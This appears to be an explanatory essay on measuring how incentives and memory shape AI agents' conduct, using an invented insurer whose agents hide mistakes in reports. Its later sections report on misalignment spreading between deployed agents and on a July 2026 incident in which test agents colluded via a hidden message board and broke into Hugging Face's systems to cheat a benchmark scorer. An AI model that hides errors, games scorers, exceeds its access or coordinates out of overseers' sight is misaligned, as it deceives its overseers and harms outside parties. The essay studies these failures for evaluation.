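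Counting the possible arrangements leads to the same conclusion without assuming anything about variances. If the team made no difference, any six of twelve separate histories were equally likely to be labelled "claims". There are 924 ways to choose those six. If all six claims rates are higher than all six audit rates, the two-sided p-value is therefore 2/924, or about 0.002. The smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, with four histories per team, and 0.1 with three. This is why Hemming and Taljaard set a minimum of four clusters per condition. With one history per team, there are only two arrangements, so the p-value is 1 whatever the result.

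Tests of consistency can also go wrong if they ignore shared memory. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) assume in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that an agent's outputs are independent once the prompt is given. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one frozen copy that is restored each time, but it fails when testers pool answers from several agents, because two answers from the same agent depend on the same notes as well as the same prompt.

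Giving every agent its own store helps separate their histories, but not entirely. All six claims agents had the same supervisor and went through the same difficult June. The twelve histories can show that this claims department changes agents in a way that this audit department doesn't, but because the insurer has only one department of each kind, they can't show that rewarding speed causes the difference. Alisch and colleagues avoided a version of this mistake when they tested whether emotional expression predicted lasting pairs in their ten repeated worlds. They counted each world of fifty agents as one observation, which left nine degrees of freedom.

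### Incentives that act through memory

Since separate histories cause so much trouble, the insurer might be tempted to get rid of them by emptying every agent's memory, or giving all twelve the same one, before comparing the teams. The trouble is that the incentives helped to write those memories. A diagram of the causes has two routes from the reward rule to an agent's conduct:

reward rule → experience → memory → conduct

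reward rule → conduct

The claims agent's April note about leaving out errors belongs to the first route, which runs through memory. On the second route, the agent reads the rule attached to today's task. Memory is a *mediator* here, meaning something that the cause affects and that affects the result. Emptying it blocks the first route and so removes the part of the incentives' effect that passes through memory.

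A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them look causally related. Removing its influence makes a comparison fairer, but removing a mediator's influence takes away some of the effect under study. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that statistics alone can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. The analyst has to know how the variable arose.

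Suppose agents with empty memories hide 15% of their mistakes under the claims rule and 11% under the audit rule. An insurer that tested only these agents would attribute 4 points of the gap to incentives and the other 16 to history alone, even though some of those 16 may exist only because the claims department spent three months rewarding speed.

### Total and direct effects

The *total effect* of the reward rule is all the difference it makes, including through changes in what agents experience and write down. A *direct effect* is the difference the rule makes with memory held fixed. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect, depending on the value at which the mediator, here memory, is held.

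| Effect | What happens to memory | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | It develops under whichever rule applies | How would agents behave if the department had rewarded something else since April? |
| Controlled direct | Every agent has the same chosen memory, or none | What will the rule do once the insurer wipes all notes or issues standard ones? |
| Natural direct | Each agent has the notes it would have written under one of the rules | What will happen if the rule changes tomorrow and agents keep their notes? |
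| Natural indirect | It changes to what the other rule would have produced, while today's rule stays the same | How much of the effect travels through the notes? |

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If we hold the patient's aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we make the patient take aspirin with or without the drug, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect at that aspirin dose is not zero. A reward rule that tempts only agents with a certain note would act like the drug, with the note in the role of aspirin.

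The controlled effect is useful when someone is actually going to fix the mediator. In an example from Schuler and colleagues, a campaign against childhood burns works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. The city is about to cap all heaters at 120°F, and officials want to know what the campaign will still achieve. Similarly, an insurer that plans to wipe its agents' notes every night needs the 4-point difference between agents with empty memories.

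Natural effects are more relevant for an insurer that lets agents keep their notes. The two splits of the 20 points in the memory exchange, 6 + 14 and 4 + 16, are each a pair of natural effects. Schuler and colleagues suggest the pair corresponding to 4 + 16 for testing whether any of the effect passes through the mediator, and the pair corresponding to 6 + 14 for testing whether any of it bypasses the mediator. They recommend reporting both when there is no reason to prefer one. For a manager about to change the rule for the existing claims agents, the relevant figure is the 6 points, because those agents already have claims notes.

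It would also be a mistake to subtract the 4-point controlled effect from the 20-point total and call the remaining 16 points the effect of memory. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this subtraction has no clear causal meaning when the cause and the mediator interact. They interact at least slightly here, which is why the two ways of splitting the gap disagree.

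Blame is a separate question from prediction. In the hiring discrimination lawsuits Pearl mentions, the court wants the direct effect of an applicant's sex or race, because the employer isn't being judged on how applicants got their qualifications. The claims department can't use that defence because its own rule helped produce the notes. Judging it by the direct effect alone would excuse most of what it did.

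### When the estimates are valid

Often nobody has run a transplant, and the analyst has only records of each agent's team, notes and conduct. Estimating natural effects from such records requires four conditions, which Schuler and colleagues list. For the insurer they amount to this:

1. No unmeasured factor affects both the team an agent joined and what is in its memory.
2. No unmeasured factor affects both the team and the agent's conduct.
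3. No unmeasured factor affects both the memory and the conduct.
4. Nothing that the team itself brought about, measured or not, affects both the memory and the conduct.

The first two are plausible if "team" means the whole department, because the agents were identical copies in April and nobody could have picked the less honest ones for claims. They fail if the insurer wants the effect of the reward rule alone, because the claims cases that came with the rule could also have affected the agents' notes and conduct. The observed 20 points are then the total effect of the department.

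*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out that assigning the treatment at random usually satisfies the first two conditions, but the third usually fails because nobody assigned the mediator. If the memory supplier gave a few agents a faulty version of its search software, those agents might both write worse notes and report their work less accurately, and the inaccurate reports would be wrongly attributed to the notes.

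The fourth assumption fails whenever the team changes something else about its agents. Suppose the claims department lets agents close cases without approval after their first month. This permission affects what they write down and makes mistakes easier to hide. Adjusting for it as if it were an ordinary background difference would bias the estimate of the direct effect, because the permission is part of what the department did.

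According to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a controlled direct effect requires only the second and third conditions.

The rule must also come before the notes, and the notes before the conduct. Over three months, this sequence repeats. An agent's conduct in April affects its experience in May, which affects its notes in June. Schuler and colleagues explain that when causes and mediators change over time, their earlier values confound the later ones, much like the permission to close cases. Probing frozen copies ensures that the notes come before the conduct being measured, but it can't show which month caused the damage.

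Agents may also affect one another, which is the subject of *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014). If contact between the teams lets the claims rule influence audit notes, the difference between the teams understates the rule's effect.

Transplants avoid most of these difficulties. When testers assign the memory at random, the third and fourth conditions hold by design. Pearl noted that measuring natural effects would require testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible, and Schuler and colleagues say no experiment can test them. With software, however, testers can send one copy of the April agent to claims and another to audit, then run either set of notes under either rule.

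Even so, if the April agent had worked in audit, its notes would have differed from run to run, so transplants measure an average over the memories it could have formed. Schuler and colleagues call this an interventional effect, and it is probably what the insurer wants anyway.

### Repeating whole histories

The remaining weakness is the small number of histories, which can be fixed only by producing more. The insurer can run the simulated three months suggested earlier with, say, 24 copies of the April agent, divided among twelve small departments that each have their own store. It randomly assigns six departments to reward speed and six to reward accuracy, and gives all twelve the same mix of cases. It then averages the probe results within each department and compares the six averages from the speed departments with the six from the accuracy departments.

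Random assignment is useful even when the agents are identical, because their circumstances can still differ. One department may get more demanding simulated customers, or run at a time of day when the provider's service is worse. Assigning the rules at random makes each of these differences equally likely to affect either side of the comparison.

The number of histories the insurer needs depends on how much they vary. If they vary as much as in the example, and each supplies 100 responses, about five histories per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points. Detecting a true gap of 10 points with the same chance would take about fifteen per rule.

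Pairing can reduce these numbers. Each stream of simulated cases can go to two departments, one under each rule, and the analysis can use the difference within each pair. Miller recommends this for two models that answer the same questions, because the variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If paired histories have a correlation of 0.5, the part of the standard error that comes from six histories per rule falls from 5.0 points to about 3.7.

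In medicine, the most efficient design for a fixed number of clusters, such as hospitals, is a crossover, in which each cluster switches from one treatment to the other. Hemming and Taljaard warn against it when the first treatment may have lasting effects. Those effects are what a study of agents with memory is meant to measure, and if a claims agent moved to audit halfway through, its history in claims could affect its results there. Unlike a hospital, the insurer can run a crossover with nothing carried over, by restoring the April copy of the agent and putting it to work in the other department.

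Running some case streams several times under the same rule would also help show how much chance matters. Departments that handle the same cases from the same starting state can differ only through random sampling and its later effects. If their agents end up with very different rates, small early accidents have large consequences. The cases matter more than chance if rates are similar among these departments but differ among departments with different cases.

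The drawback is cost. Alisch and colleagues used 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors to run their ten worlds. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance lies before committing to a design. The pilot's estimates then show how to divide the budget. If one history costs C and one probe costs c, the most efficient number of probes per history is

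m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If ρ is 0.05 and a history costs as much as 500 probes, this comes to about 97. The insurer's 100 probes per agent would then be about right, and any further money would be better spent on more histories.

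## What agreement or difference between teams shows

However the insurer spends its budget, it ends up with a set of rates, and somebody still has to decide what caused them. These are the invented rates at which its agents hide mistakes under each reward rule and with each kind of memory:

| | No memory | Audit memory | Claims memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rule | 11% | 10% | 24% |
| Claims rule | 15% | 14% | 30% |

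Most real results are mixtures like this one. It helps to know what the pure patterns look like, and what else could produce them.

| Pattern | What it supports | Rival explanation | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct survives an emptied memory in every team | A disposition of the model | Something else that all the teams share, such as company-wide instructions or training on live use | Remove the shared instructions; run the probes on the release checkpoint and on a different model |
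| The conduct follows the role, whichever memory the agent has | Present incentives | Something else that comes with the role, such as a permission or an odd phrase in the rule | Change only what the rule rewards; separately, reword the rule without changing what it rewards |
| The conduct follows the memory, whichever role the agent has | History | Disruption from unfamiliar notes | Load notes from a third department, and reload each agent's own notes as a sham transplant |
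| The conduct appears only when role and memory coincide | Incentives and history acting together | Agents ignore notes that don't fit their job | Rewrite the notes to suit the other role but keep the suspect lesson |

The figure is 11% for agents with no memory under the audit rule. Switching to the claims rule adds 4 points, and then loading the claims notes adds 15, which gives the claims agents' 30%.

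Only the 11% rate looks like a disposition, and even that is uncertain. The insurer might tell all its agents to sound confident in reports, which could discourage them from admitting mistakes in any department. If the rate falls to 2% without that instruction, removing it is an easy fix. The insurer can also test a second model with the same instructions and probes. If agents running on that model hide no mistakes, something about the first model must matter. If they also hide 11%, the cause may be the instructions, the probes, or similar training at the two developers.

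When the conduct changes with the role, the model may still be part of the cause. A tendency to do whatever the current rule rewards also comes from training, and another model might hide mistakes equally often under both rules. The department can solve its immediate problem by changing the rule.

The fourth pattern, in which claims notes raise the rate only under the claims rule, is the easiest to misread. An audit agent with those notes may be behaving well because its own rule gives it no reason to hide anything, or because it disregards notes about another team's job. If its rate rises from 10% to 25% after testers rewrite the notes in the audit team's vocabulary, the mismatch between the notes and the agent's job was masking an effect of history.

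### False agreement

Agreement between teams can also be misleading, for example when two differences cancel out. The claims rule might raise an agent's rate by 10 points while its notes, full of reprimands from a strict supervisor, lower it by 10. The claims team would then look just like the audit team in ordinary work, and only an exchange of memories would reveal the differences.

The other way is for a habit to spread through a shared store. Suppose claims agent two discovers in May that reports go through faster when they leave out mistakes, and writes this in a tips file that both teams read. By July, all twelve agents hide 25% of their mistakes.

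To check whether a common habit spread in this way, the insurer can start twelve copies from the April state, give them the same simulated work, and prevent any contact between them. If one of the twelve takes up the habit by itself, the model seldom invents it but readily adopts it from colleagues. Both tendencies come from training, so the developer still has something to fix, although the remedy may be different. A model that often invents the habit needs retraining. If the model mainly copies it, separating the memory stores might be enough. (Agents can pick up conduct just by watching one another, as in the collusion games that Han and colleagues ran.)

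Timing also helps identify the cause. A habit that spreads should start with one agent or a few, and reach others after they have read something from an agent that already has it. A common disposition should appear even in agents that have never had any contact. A change in all the agents at once is harder to interpret, because a model update or a new company policy could cause it as easily as a message.

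Emptying the memory helps only if testers empty all of it. If the audit agents have copied the tip into their private notes, deleting the shared file will leave the habit in place and make it look even more like a disposition.

### Spread after release

In the insurer's example, the lesson spreads by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries about a more dangerous kind of spread. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, it argues that a model whose motives are mostly benign at release could develop dangerous ones across much of its deployment. Misalignment here means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

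A model might adopt a harmful goal only in unusual circumstances, such as when someone gives it a very ambitious task with real resources. Tests before release may never include those circumstances. The model could then pass the tests without recognising them or deceiving anyone, because it would not yet have the harmful goal.

Suppose it adopts such a goal in one task in 10,000. A test of 2,000 tasks then has an 82% chance of finding no cases. If the company then runs 100,000 tasks, it should expect about ten.

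Ten cases in 100,000 might not matter much if they stayed separate. But an agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to give other agents the same goal, since more of them would then work towards it. It might do this through a shared codebase, memory files or the internet. A more capable agent might tamper with other agents' instructions or with the servers that run them. The goal could also spread unintentionally, because models tend to continue behaviour they find in their context.

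Redwood Research considers this the most plausible route to consistent, adversarial misalignment in the near future, but still quite unlikely with current AIs, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Its real-world example is the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler on X. This is weak evidence for the more serious danger, because the behaviour was conspicuous and the episode doesn't show how much of the similarity between Grok's replies came from spread. A change in Grok's common instructions could also make many of its replies alike.

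The argument is stronger as a criticism of how companies assess risk. Redwood Research reviewed several company reports, and only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos wasn't good enough at making long plans and carrying them out secretly. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expects that limit to disappear soon. It also doubts that a clean record in earlier deployments will be very reassuring, since each new model is more capable than those before it. It wants the overall assessment to consider whether a model's motives remain stable in use.

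Learning during deployment could change an agent's goals in at least two other ways, and comparing teams would not detect them all equally well.

Deployment can reward behavior the developer would not have chosen to reward. Before release, a developer can select training tasks and remove those that teach bad habits. After release, the agent learns from whatever its work rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent that learns from similar rewards may do the same. If so, teams with different rewards should diverge. Teams with similar rewards may develop the same habit without any contact, even at different companies.

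The other is *value systematisation*, in which an agent reflects on its goals and starts treating several values as cases of one simpler principle. People do something similar when they move from ordinary morality to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare counts. An agent with persistent memory could save such a conclusion, and copies of one model might well reach it separately. Isolating the copies then wouldn't reveal that they had learned it, because the isolated copies would change too. Testers would have to compare them with copies saved before the change. This is mostly speculation so far, and researchers disagree about whether agents would question their high-level goals at all.

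Spread from agent to agent, often called *memetic spread*, is the easiest of the three to isolate because testers can cut the connection between agents. It is also the one with a large real-world case to examine.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents influenced one another.

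OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a software repository they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, though METR could not rule out that a few ran on other models. This is therefore close to a same-model case. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set of agents that used the message board. If it also accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, roughly 29% of its agents on the board took part in the attack, compared with 62% of the internal model's. The models may therefore have differed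 in how readily they joined, but these figures are rough, and the two groups may also have had different tasks, budgets and starting times.

There is good evidence that joining the attack spread through the board. Participation among the board's users was about 20% when one agent confirmed a way in, then rose above 90%. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but went ahead, partly because of "peers doing it". Agents also copied one another's conventions for organising messages.

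However, the habit of building message boards doesn't seem to have depended on the messages earlier agents had left. On 6 July, before these runs began, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh one, which erased everything those agents had written there and in effect emptied a shared memory. New agents started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some of them had built another board. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board built the one that became popular.

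That looks like the first pattern in the table, and the same rival explanations apply. Agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May. If training rewarded what they achieved that way, the habit could be in the weights, and erasing messages would not remove it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agents also shared a reason to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

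The agents' reasoning gives some idea of what the board contributed. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. Ninety-seven were labeled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Most may already have had a motive and learned only of the opportunity from the board, or they may have picked up their interest in the scorer from the board too, since agents had been discussing it there for days. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

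One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Other agents expressed ethical doubts but rarely acted on them.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts cover only those that used the board. Without a group of similar agents that had no board, we can't tell how many would have attacked an outside company by themselves. METR could not run that experiment because it had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read most of the transcripts. Because the attackers shared a board, their behavior is much closer to evidence from one history than from 700 separate ones.

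Different parts of the conduct probably have different explanations. Agents repeatedly, and to some extent independently, built boards and looked for ways to cheat, so those habits probably came from the model or the benchmark. The choice of Hugging Face as a target seems to have spread through the board. Asking only whether "the misconduct" was a disposition would miss this difference.

### One disposition and many histories

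A defender of the original inference could accept all this and still hold that the model has a single disposition, which is the complete pattern of what it would do after each possible history. Agents that behave differently after different histories would then be showing different parts of the same disposition. Similarly, a sugar lump in the packet is as soluble as one dissolving in tea.

The notation from Pacchiardi and colleagues makes this precise. If z₀ is the agent's state at release and U is the rule by which each exchange changes it, then

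zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

where x is the input, y the output and r the feedback. A history H is the whole sequence of exchanges. Write f(H, x) for the chance that an agent with history H hides its mistake on probe x. If all twelve of the insurer's agents began with the same z₀ and have the same update rule, they share the same f. They hide mistakes at different rates because each has a different H.

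This reply is correct, and it also settles how to treat weights that change during deployment. If z₀ contains the release weights, any later training is part of the history. The reply also suggests that the developer is responsible for f and the operator for many of the histories, though a developer that retrains the model on live use is responsible for some of those too.

This reply rules out very little, because some f would fit the twelve agents even if their rates were all wildly different. We learn almost nothing from the claim that a model has one disposition in this sense until somebody describes the shape of f, for example by claiming that the rate stays below 5% after any ordinary history, or that rewards for speed raise it.

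How a model's results vary across histories can matter more than their average. Suppose model A hides 14% of its mistakes whatever its history, while model B hides 5% after nine in ten histories and 95% after the rest. Both average 14%. If a fresh copy of model B hides 5%, model B will look much safer in a test before release. It may even be safer for a company that can recognise and prevent the histories that lead to 95%. For anyone else, it will sometimes produce an agent that hides too many mistakes to be used.

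The reply also doesn't help a manager who has to decide about one agent. A dishonest clerk is still dishonest even if a different upbringing would have made him honest. Likewise, the manager needs the value of f at the history this agent has actually had.

Contact between agents complicates the mapping further. If agents share a memory store, one agent's output becomes part of another's history, and a rare response from one can change all the others. Testing single agents on a wide range of histories would not reveal this, so testers would also have to run agents in groups.

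### Testing whole trajectories

To learn the shape of f, testers have to give agents many histories and see how the agents change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose basing evaluation on such tests, to map the kinds of behaviour a system can develop and to forecast how a particular deployed system will change.

Testers would do the mapping in sandboxes, where many copies go through long simulated histories in parallel. They would write some of the histories, including hostile ones. In others, simulated users would react to what the agent does, or the agent would choose its own next step. At regular intervals, the testers would pause each copy's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies, much as the insurer does with frozen copies.

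The results would then serve as training data for a forecasting program. Each example would contain an agent's state, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. An insurer could use such a program to estimate from a claims agent's state in May how often it will hide mistakes in July, in time to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one small precedent, in which Bigelow and colleagues predicted how a model's behaviour would change as evidence built up in its context. Forecasting behaviour over months of work is much harder, and the proposal as a whole is untested.

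One obstacle is that tiny differences between agents may grow. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small initial difference δ₀ increases roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. Suppose a difference between two agents doubles every week. A gap of 0.1 percentage points, too small for any practical test to detect, becomes 10 points in under seven weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Nobody has established whether agents with memory behave like this, but it is plausible, since one saved note can affect what an agent does and therefore what it saves next.

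Agents may settle into one of several stable patterns, which mathematicians call *attractors*. A claims agent that reads a note about not mentioning errors may mention fewer of them, get good feedback, and write more such notes. Another agent that never writes the first note may stay honest indefinitely. If all the simulated histories happen to lead to the honest pattern, testers will see no sign of the other one.

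Sandbox testing also has practical difficulties. An agent may recognise the sandbox as a test and behave differently, and simulated customers may not resemble real ones. Testing every deployed agent after every change isn't feasible when each one learns from its own user, so the proposal includes forecasting.

Developers could make forecasting easier by designing systems whose differences shrink over time, or by limiting how much an agent can learn before someone checks it. They could also pause or partly undo its learning when forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are voluntary and that a developer under commercial pressure may skip them.

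### Histories nobody has tested

Even a very good sandbox leaves most histories untested. If an agent's working day can be one of ten kinds, there are 10⁹⁰ possible sequences over ninety days. Random sampling helps, but if none of 300 sampled histories produces a bad agent, up to 1% of all histories could still produce one, at 95% confidence. A company with 10,000 agents might then have 100 bad ones.

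As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a single pair of nearly identical agents that drift far apart is enough to show that small differences can matter, but showing that they never matter would require a guarantee that covers every possible state.

Nobody can try every input on a frozen model either, and we still learn something useful by trying a few thousand. Testing a sample of histories can be useful in the same way if similar histories lead to similar conduct. In the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the order of past interactions mattered little for most kinds of memory. If order didn't matter at all, the 10⁹⁰ sequences would reduce to about 1.7 trillion mixtures of days. That is still far too many to test, but if conduct changes gradually from one mixture to the next, testing a few hundred well-chosen mixtures could describe it reasonably well. Testers can check whether it does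 by comparing pairs of agents with similar histories and counting how often they differ sharply.

The objection therefore matters more for some conclusions than for others. An insurer that wants to know whether its claims department makes agents less honest can sample the kinds of history that the department produces. But sampling can't support a developer's promise that *no* history will turn its model against its users, because an attacker would choose the history on purpose.
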